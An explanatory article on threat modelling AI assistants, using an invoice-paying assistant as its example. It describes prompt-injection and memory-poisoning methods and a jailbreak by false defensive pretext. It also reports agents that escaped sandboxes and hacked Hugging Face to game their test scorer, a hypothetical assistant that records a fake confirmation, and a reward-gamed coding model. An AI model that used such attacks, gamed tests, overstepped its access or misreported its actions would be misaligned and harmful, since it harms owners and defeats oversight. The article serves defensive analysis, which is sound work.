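# Threat modelling an AI assistant that can be manipulated, misused or misaligned

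## What are the three roles an AI assistant can play in an attack?

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, from whom, and how it could be harmed. Security teams write threat models for banking apps, hospital networks and cars, ideally while the design can still change, and AI assistants need them too. An AI assistant here is any language model connected to tools, data and permissions so that it can act for someone, whether it answers customers, edits a company's code or pays its bills.

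An AI assistant can be a victim, a tool or an adversary in an attack. In the victim role, an outsider who lacks the assistant's authority manipulates it into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. In the tool role, a person with access to the assistant deliberately directs it to cause harm. In the adversary role, the assistant knowingly acts against the intent of its developer or owner, with no human attacker directing it. Early threat modellers dealt with tricked programs and dishonest users, but they had little reason to think about software with aims of its own.

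### How security teams model threats

*Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises threat modelling around four questions for a team: what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by a group of practitioners, lists nearly the same four.

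Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* is a typical guide to the procedure. The team first lists the system's assets, meaning anything of value that needs protection, such as money, passwords and customers' trust. It then draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's parts and the data that passes between them, and marks the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line where the system must check incoming data and requests before accepting them. For example, one runs between the public internet and a company's private network, and another runs between a user's programs and the core of the operating system.

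After drawing the diagram, the team tries to think like an attacker. Microsoft calls this the hardest and most important step, and advises teams to question their own assumptions, such as that a cloud provider is trustworthy or that everyone who has logged in means well. For each threat, the team writes down who the attacker is, what must already be true for the attack to work, what the attacker does, and what happens to the assets.

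The attacker in such a record is normally a person. Designers treat components more simply. They either trust a component and let its requests through, or put it outside the boundary and check whatever comes from it. Security engineers know that trusted components fail, and the Microsoft guide tells them to "assume breach" by building each layer of defence as though an attacker had already got past the others. But they still think of a breach as something an attacker does to a component, and don't expect a component such as a payment server to go wrong on purpose.

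An AI assistant fits badly on either side of a threat model's line between "trusted" and "outside". Ordinary software treats text from outside as data, but a language model takes in conversation and instructions as one stream, as Microsoft explains in its 2026 guidance on threat modelling for AI. A stranger's text can therefore work as a command without a break-in. An assistant could also cause harm from inside the boundary. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warns that an agent (an assistant that works through many steps alone) could pursue misaligned aims with access that its owner legitimately granted, gathering data and credentials through steps that the rules individually permit. This is an argument about what could happen and isn't evidence of how often it does, but a diagram with only "trusted" and "outside" on it has no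 place to record the possibility.

### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to handle its supplier invoices. The assistant reads supplier email, looks up supplier records, keeps notes between sessions and pays invoices up to 5,000 euros. Staff in the accounts department can give it instructions. The company owns and runs the assistant, and a separate AI developer trained the model inside it.

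Each payment the assistant makes goes through two checks before it reaches the bank. The first is a fixed rule, written in a few lines of ordinary code, which confirms that the payee is in the supplier records and that the amount is within the limit. The second is a review by another copy of the same model.

The obvious assets are the money and the suppliers' bank details. Microsoft would add the integrity of the assistant's instructions and actions, which teams tend to protect less well than a database. One trust boundary belongs between the email inbox and the assistant, and another between the assistant and the payment system. The assistant's notes are easier to overlook. The designer is likely to treat them as internal, but the notes the assistant reads on Tuesday may include text it copied from a stranger's email on Monday. Microsoft identifies this kind of storage and reuse as a place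 where assumptions about trust "quietly accumulate".

### Whose intent, and whose authority?

Suppose a company has paid a cleaning firm 4,800 euros for work the firm never did. The fixed rule let the payment through because the firm is a genuine supplier and the sum is under the limit. To work out what happened, the company needs to know whose intent caused the harm and whose authority the payment used, meaning whose permission made the system carry it out.

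| Case | Whose intent drives the harm | Whose authority the payment uses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim role | An outsider's | The authority the company gave the assistant |
| Tool role | That of a person with access, rightful or stolen | That person's right, or stolen right, to instruct the assistant |
| Adversary role | The assistant's own | The authority the company gave the assistant |
| Honest mistake | Nobody's | The authority the company gave the assistant |

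In the version where the assistant is the victim, the owner of the cleaning firm sends an invoice and adds, in white text on a white background, that the company has confirmed the work and no matching order is necessary. The assistant treats this line as an instruction and pays. This is prompt injection, in which an assistant treats text placed in its input as instructions although the text's author had no right to instruct it. The firm's owner may submit invoices but not approve them, and so uses the assistant's power to approve them. Security engineers have long called a program in that position a confused deputy.

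In another case, the invoice is clean, but a clerk in the accounts department has agreed to split the money with the supplier. The clerk tells the assistant to pay, and it pays. The assistant has correctly identified who may instruct it, because the company gave the clerk that right. An intruder who logs in with the clerk's stolen password also belongs in this category. The intruder has no more right to the money than the supplier had, but the order arrives through a channel that the assistant is supposed to obey. The distinction matters because even a perfect defence against instructions hidden in email would stop only the white text, not the clerk.

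When the assistant is the adversary, no human has to be dishonest. Suppose the model learned in training to pursue a short queue of unpaid invoices rather than correct payments. It finds no order that matches the cleaning firm's invoice, and it works out from the company's policy that the company would not want this invoice paid. It pays anyway and records in its notes a telephone confirmation that never took place. "Intent" here means that the assistant selects actions that lead to an outcome, although it could tell that its developer or owner does not want that outcome. The term does not imply malice or feelings.

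Finally, suppose that the company did order the cleaning, then cancelled by telephone, and nobody updated the records. The assistant finds an order that matches the invoice, so it pays the invoice, even though nobody wanted the wrong result.

The bank statement shows the same line in all four cases. Three of them (the trick, the misaligned model and the blunder) also have the same answer in the authority column, so a lower payment limit would reduce the damage from each. Those three differ only in intent, which the accounts don't record.

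### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, April 2025) also sorts harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent. It divides the risks from AI into four areas. The paper focuses on harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, but it defines the areas to cover harms from AI in general, including smaller ones like the 4,800 euro case.

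Misuse occurs when a user, as the adversary, intentionally has the system cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, which makes the AI the adversary. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing that it will. Structural risks come from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, where no change to one person or one system would have prevented the harm. Examples include a gradual drift of political and economic responsibilities to AI, which a threat model for one company's invoices does little to address.

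Shah and colleagues divided the areas this way because different causes call for different remedies, and they state that the areas can overlap and are not exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) outside the developer's control, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They expect that defenders in such a case should mostly combine the remedies for each.

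Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly. Behaviour counts as misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic" reason that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the model or in the training that produced it. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. In their example, an assistant tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. If nobody told the assistant about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

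Under this definition, the adversary role covers more than plotting. Shah and colleagues count flattering the user as misalignment, and also a lending model that marks down applicants from minority groups. Their hypothetical coding system is closer to the invoice case. Its developers reward it for each software change that goes live, so it learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look and ends up working against them.

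### Why an honest mistake is a separate case

The telephone cancellation is a mistake in this sense, because the model lacked a fact that somebody remembered. Adding the cancellation to the records would fix the problem. More information would not have helped with the assistant that invented a telephone call, because it already had the information it needed. Shah and colleagues name greater capability as a major remedy for mistakes, but in the adversary role it could make matters worse by making the false note more convincing.

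Test results are also a less reliable guide to future behaviour when there is an opponent. If the assistant pays 10,000 ordinary invoices and gets three wrong, the company can roughly estimate next month's error rate, provided that next month's invoices are similar. A hostile supplier deliberately sends invoices that are different, and can keep rewording the hidden text until something works. A misaligned assistant might behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

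Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside for the rest of their paper because ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error very rare, and because defences built to withstand an adversary should also catch most mistakes. That is a reasonable assumption for catastrophes, but less so for accounts payable, where small errors are routine and the fixed rule let the cancelled job through along with everything else. Microsoft notes that language models can also produce different outputs from the same input, so the assistant may query an invoice on one run and pay it on the next without anyone having interfered. A threat model should therefore list mistakes without attributing them to an attacker.

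### Where the manipulated assistant belongs

DeepMind's division of risks has no separate area for the invoice with the white text. Misuse is a poor fit, because the company and its clerk are innocent. One could stretch "user" to include the supplier, whose words steer the model, but some of the remedies for misuse would then not work. Shah and colleagues propose, among other things, vetting users and restricting those who often set off alarms, and the supplier has no account to restrict. Misalignment fits only if a trained readiness to obey any instruction counts as an intrinsic reason for the harm. "Mistake" comes closest to describing what the assistant did, but this case involves an adversary.

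Other organisations have categorised these risks differently. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) classed an assistant "misled by a third party" under misaligned goals. The same category included plain misunderstandings, such as an assistant deleting every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. OpenAI reorganised the document a year later (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new list of risks consists of manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. These are close to the victim, adversary and tool roles, except that the adversary category also includes mistakes. Mowshowitz objects to this and would separate misaligned goals from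 errors of execution.

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, has a different gap. It covers models that attackers have manipulated or sabotaged, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. It excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, a large part of the tool role, which NIST addresses in separate guidelines. None of these lists is wrong for its purpose, but a company could overlook the supplier if it copied DeepMind's headings into its threat model, or the clerk if it copied NIST's.

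Security engineers have mostly studied the victim and tool roles, which have close parallels in older software, while alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have studied the adversary role. The same event can look different to each group. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. OpenAI later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

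## How do outsiders and users turn an assistant to harmful ends?

An outsider turns an assistant to harmful ends by placing text where the assistant will read it, and a user does so by giving it instructions. One of the clearest accounts of the outsider's method predates language models and describes a program with no intelligence.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), software architect Norm Hardy recounts events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could also name a file to receive its debugging information, which helps programmers find errors.

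Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers had the compiler record statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the customers' billing file.

One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, which it did, and allowed it. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the bills, and Tymshare lost them.

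Had the operating system checked the customer's permissions instead, it would have refused. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to state which of them it was using for a given file. He called it a confused deputy. The invoice assistant is in much the same position:

| | Hardy's compiler | The invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
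| What an outsider may ask for | A translated program and a file of debugging information | The processing of an invoice |
| Authority from the owner | Write to any file in SYSX | Pay any listed supplier up to 5,000 euros |
| Why the owner granted it | To record usage statistics | To pay for work the company ordered |
| What the outsider supplies | The name of a file | An invoice with a hidden line of text |
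| What the outsider could not do alone | Write to the billing file | Approve a payment |
| Result | The compiler destroys the bills | The assistant pays for cleaning that nobody did |

Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The compiler's programmers could not have made it reject file names in SYSX, because the directory did not exist when they wrote the code, and some people had good reasons to save files there. Banning only the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until somebody else gave the compiler permission to write to the directory. Similarly, if an assistant only sorts supplier email, a hidden instruction in an invoice can do little harm to the company. Once someone connects the assistant to the payment system, the same email-reading code becomes dangerous. A threat model therefore needs revision whenever an assistant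 gains a permission.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, and Tymshare would give it one for the statistics file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. This works because the compiler's code always puts the debugging information in the customer's file and the statistics in Tymshare's. An assistant decides how to use its permissions by reading text, some of which the outsider wrote, rather than by following fixed code.

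### Why a language model mixes up data and instructions

The compiler used the Tymshare customer's file name as a file name, whereas the white text on the cleaning firm's invoice starts as data and ends up working as an instruction. Web developers had already faced a similar problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website builds its queries by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change everything stored there.

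Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C called it dangerous to compare the two attacks, because the comparison can lead people to expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

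A database distinguishes commands from stored values, so an engineer can enforce the separation. A language model has only one operation, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. The company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice all reach the invoice assistant as parts of that text. Developers can mark the invoice as data and train the model to give less weight to orders inside it, but the mark is just more text, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those orders. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain whatever access the assistant's tools provide.

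SQL injection took a long time to bring under control. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

His argument gives a good reason to doubt that any model will refuse every injected instruction, but it can't be used to predict how often a particular model will obey one. A company would much rather have a model that obeys once in a million attempts than one that obeys every other time, even though both lack a firm boundary.

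### How the text gets in

In direct prompt injection, the attacker messages the assistant directly. Suppose the company opens a chat page where suppliers can ask when they will be paid. A supplier is allowed to ask about its own invoices, but not to change the rules the company gave the assistant. A supplier who types a message that gets the assistant to drop those rules has committed direct prompt injection.

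In an indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the assistant and instead plants instructions in text it will later read, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV to get past the software that screens candidates. Coding assistants are also vulnerable, because they read files that strangers wrote. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, acknowledged such a problem in two of the division's coding tools. The programmer had to have a chat open and direct the assistant to a malicious file, but the assistant could then run certain commands without asking for confirmation. Some of the files hid their instructions in invisible characters.

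One of the best-known cases is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass confidential material to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said that no customer had been affected, so EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack can work on a widely used product, but not that anyone used it to steal data.

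An assistant with a memory gives an injected instruction somewhere to stay. If a supplier's email gets the invoice assistant to note that the cleaning firm no longer needs purchase orders, the assistant may act on that note every month, long after somebody has deleted the email. This is memory poisoning. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on ChatGPT in 2024. He used untrusted content to plant a false memory, after which the app sent him copies of the user's later conversations, until OpenAI closed the route by which the data left. A poisoned note is hard to spot because the assistant wrote it. Whoever reviews the notes will find the same style and format as in all the genuine ones. (Poisoned training data is a different problem, since it changes the model before the company ever installs it.)

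Attackers can also exploit the assistant's tools, meaning any programs it calls, such as the one that looks up a supplier's bank details. An attacker who controls the lookup can have it return a different account number. The assistant then pays the wrong account even though it followed its instructions correctly, and the company's fixed rule will not stop the payment if it relies on the same records. A compromised tool can also return text that the assistant treats as an order, which is indirect injection from a source that designers tend to trust more than email.

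The software that connects a model to its tools can also fail, even if the model makes no error. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reported a flaw in the program that underlies Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant. If a programmer opened a malicious project folder and agreed to trust it, the program could automatically run commands from the folder's configuration files. AWS classed this as a failure to enforce a trust boundary. A model that recognised every injected instruction could not have prevented the attack, because the commands did not need to pass through the model.

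### How often injection succeeds

Some of the most detailed figures come from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

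The organisers built 41 scenarios. The assistant used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or email in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes the text of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to use it to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline.

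An attempt counted as a success only if the assistant took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a second judge scored the answer. The organisers required concealment because users usually look at the final answer and rarely read the long record of what the assistant did.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded more often against assistants that used tools, like the invoice assistant (4.8 per cent), than against those that operated a computer (3.1 per cent) or wrote code (2.5 per cent).

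A seventeenfold difference between models means training matters a good deal, even without a firm boundary between data and instructions. General ability seems to matter less, so a company cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science and found only a weak correlation, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

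The kind of text that worked best also fits David C's explanation. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and imitating the assistant's own reasoning had the highest success rate. A model receives other people's text and its own reasoning in the same stream, so it may confuse them more easily than a person would confuse a stranger's letter with their own thoughts.

#### From a success rate to a risk

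Even a 0.5 per cent success rate leaves a risk, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts, since 0.995¹³⁹ is just under a half. At 8.5 per cent, eight attempts would be enough. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. But successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so there was little sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find.

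A crooked supplier could hardly send the company 139 doctored invoices without anyone noticing, but could practise on another model first. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Practising on a weak model was much less useful against a strong one, as none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. One attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

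The competition was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. A supplier would have to guess how the invoice assistant works. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. They did not study longer attacks that adapt to the assistant's replies.

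The requirement for concealment, by contrast, makes the 8.5 per cent figure understate how often Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action. It did so in about 16 per cent of attempts, but in nearly half of those its final answer failed the second judge. The figure excludes these cases, although a fraudulent payment is still harmful when an invoice assistant admits to making it.

The models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. When the researchers replayed a set of successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Even if a much smaller share of attacks worked, an assistant that reads thousands of outside messages a day could still fail often.

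### When the orders come through the proper channel

A clerk who tells the assistant to pay a crooked supplier doesn't need prompt injection. Companies have always had employees who abuse their access, and an assistant mostly changes how much one of them can do. The clerk no longer has to search the accounts by hand for suppliers whose invoices nobody questions, because the assistant can list them in seconds. But the assistant might also point out that an invoice has no matching order, whereas a payment form accepts whatever the clerk enters. The clerk can then lie about the order, and the assistant may be unable to check.

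An intruder can get the same service by stealing a session. After someone logs in, a website usually gives the browser a temporary code that stands in for the password, and anyone who copies the code can act as that person until it expires. An intruder in an accounts system normally has to work out where everything is, but the invoice assistant can explain it. Its notes may also include details that aren't in any database, such as which manager approves payments without reading them.

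Malicious software can also instruct an assistant to do harm. In July 2025, a hacker got unauthorised code into the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and Amazon distributed it as version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) found that the extension's build system held an access token with overly broad permissions. According to Tenable's vulnerability entry *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the extension started and tried to call the Amazon Q assistant on the programmer's computer. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) says the aim was to delete the programmer's files and cloud resources.

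The attack failed because a syntax error in the hacker's code kept the call from reaching the assistant. AWS told users to move to version 1.85.0. Because the attack failed through luck rather than any defence, the case is better evidence of attackers' aims than of how well such attacks work.

If the call had gone through, the order would have reached the assistant as a command from the programmer's own computer. That puts the case in the tool role, with stolen access, even though the programmer had done nothing wrong. The method would appeal to an attacker because security software looks for code that deletes files, and here the attacker only needs to deliver a request. The assistant already on the computer can work out the commands.

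### Attacks that AI systems carry out for their operators

People also use assistants to attack people and organisations that have never used them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and succeeded in a small number of cases. According to a news summary, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from first surveying a target to preparing stolen data for removal. People chose the targets and made the main decisions.

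The operators got past the developer's safeguards by telling Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. This is a form of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse. The campaign belongs in the tool role, although Claude was arguably also a victim, since it was deceived much as the invoice assistant was by the white text. The people who deceived Claude were also the people instructing it, through accounts they controlled, and Claude had no authority over the target organisations for them to use.

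Anthropic is in the best position to describe the campaign because it holds the records of what the agent did, but this also leaves outsiders with little means of checking the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. The figure also depends on how one counts "the work". The agent sometimes overstated or invented findings, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

A year later, Google reported an attack with no such human involvement. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents it as part of a move from simple prompting to systems made up of several agents. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) describes the central system, which Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". It watches widely used software for security updates and compares the code before and after each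 one to infer which flaw the update repaired. It then writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and runs it against websites that have not yet installed the update. The system uses both commercial models and models that run on the hackers' own computers.

Google described the hackers as Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. Data on one of the hackers' servers suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts believe this is the first attack that AI ran from end to end.

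The people who built the system are the adversary, even though no human was present during the attack. They supplied it with access to models and wanted the websites broken into, and it did what they intended. How independently an assistant acts is separate from whose purpose it serves, so if a threat model listed every autonomous attack as "rogue AI", defenders would focus on the wrong party in cases like this. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, no person had told OpenAI's models to attack the platform.

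Anthropic could see the espionage campaign in its own records and close the accounts. The other operation used a model that ran on the hackers' own computers, so no provider could see the requests or close an account.

Both cases mainly give the company with the invoice assistant a reason to expect faster attacks from outside. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026. Most of them did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. A company that used to have weeks to install an update may now have much less time. Neither operation depended on an assistant inside the victim's organisation, so nothing in the design of the invoice assistant would have prevented them.

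### Meta's support assistant and the border between the roles

Some incidents are harder to classify. In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Hackers asked it to send the reset code for someone else's account to their own email address. It did, and they used the code to set a new password and take over the account.

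The hackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, and briefly covered them with pro-Iranian images, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. They also seized short account names that they could resell. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, found in a filing with the state of Maine that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people. The filing also showed that the takeovers had begun around 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered the problem. The true number of victims may be lower. In a letter to another state, Meta called its count there an upper bound, because some people who reset their passwords may have been the rightful owners. The method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login.

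Journalists wrote that the hackers had tricked the chatbot, but Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the AI tool "worked properly". It attributes the fault to a separate piece of code that should have compared the hacker's email address with the one on file. Meta has an interest in defending its AI product, but the explanation is plausible, and the remedy the letter describes is to repair the email address check.

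The support assistant belongs in the victim role because the reset used only Meta's authority. The hackers did resemble users misusing a tool, since Meta had opened the assistant to the public and they gave it orders through the intended channel. But being allowed to talk to the assistant did not entitle them to everything it could do. Unlike the clerk, or a thief with the clerk's session, they neither had the right to order the reset nor had stolen it from someone who did.

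If Meta's account is correct, the support assistant was a confused deputy of Hardy's original kind and probably not a victim of prompt injection. The hackers supplied an email address and the system used it as one, just as the compiler used the name of the billing file as a file name. The attack did not require the system to treat data as an instruction. The missing safeguard was an ordinary check that two addresses matched. A security team that tested only whether the model resisted hidden instructions could have judged the assistant safe.

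In both cases, the danger comes from letting the assistant make changes to an account. A support chatbot that only explains how to reset a password cannot give away an account. The invoice assistant could become dangerous in the same way if the company let it change bank details on request, to avoid updating supplier records by hand. Suppliers do change banks, so an email with a new account number is normal. If a stranger sent one in the cleaning firm's name and nothing compared the sender with the firm's contact details on file, the company would pay the firm's next genuine invoice to the stranger. The fixed rule would still confirm that the payee was in the records.

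## What evidence shows that an assistant can itself be the threat?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, and nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. The incident is one of the best-documented cases of an AI acting as the adversary, because OpenAI published a technical report on it and let outside researchers read more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

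### A test that some agents could not pass honestly

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out every other method. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

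METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers get. It switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking, and left out the standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions in its commercial products. It also did not connect the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Instead, OpenAI relied on isolating each agent, which was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, without internet access.

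### The break-in

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that agents used for installing software. Other agents found and answered it. METR found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. Agents had also reached the internet, and on 10 July one found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others.

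The next day, agents began to run their own commands on Hugging Face's computers. About 700 joined in, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had spent at least four hours on the message board before the attack started.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had run commands on 41 of the production servers that process the platform's datasets and taken full control of at least one machine. They had downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They had also copied private data, some of it into a public dataset. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, but nobody merged it. On the way to Hugging Face's systems, agents had also taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud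 computing service.

OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after agents had turned to its own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The next day it connected this to the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Its account of the harm to Hugging Face is detailed, but it comes from the company whose models did the damage, and OpenAI is poorly placed to judge what the clean-up cost.

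### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag (the answer) for any task in their test. They did not submit the flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first night and received full marks.

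Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored. METR had an AI system review the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned getting at the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. An agent could have several reasons, but the main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference is hard to settle, because a record of another attempt could help with either aim, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. On both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for a way to pass the test.

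Whether the agents could tell that the attack was unwanted also matters for the adversary role. METR checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged in their chain of thought that it was. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

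Some agents did hold back. One called the attack malicious and didn't take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using the stolen credentials. Ethical concerns like these rarely changed what agents did. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

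This failure differs from the cleaning job that somebody cancelled by phone, because the agents already knew they had no permission. However, some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate.

### How much the investigation could establish

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and they agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The later attack on OpenAI's own cluster was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except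 where indicated in the text.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions in drafting the report.

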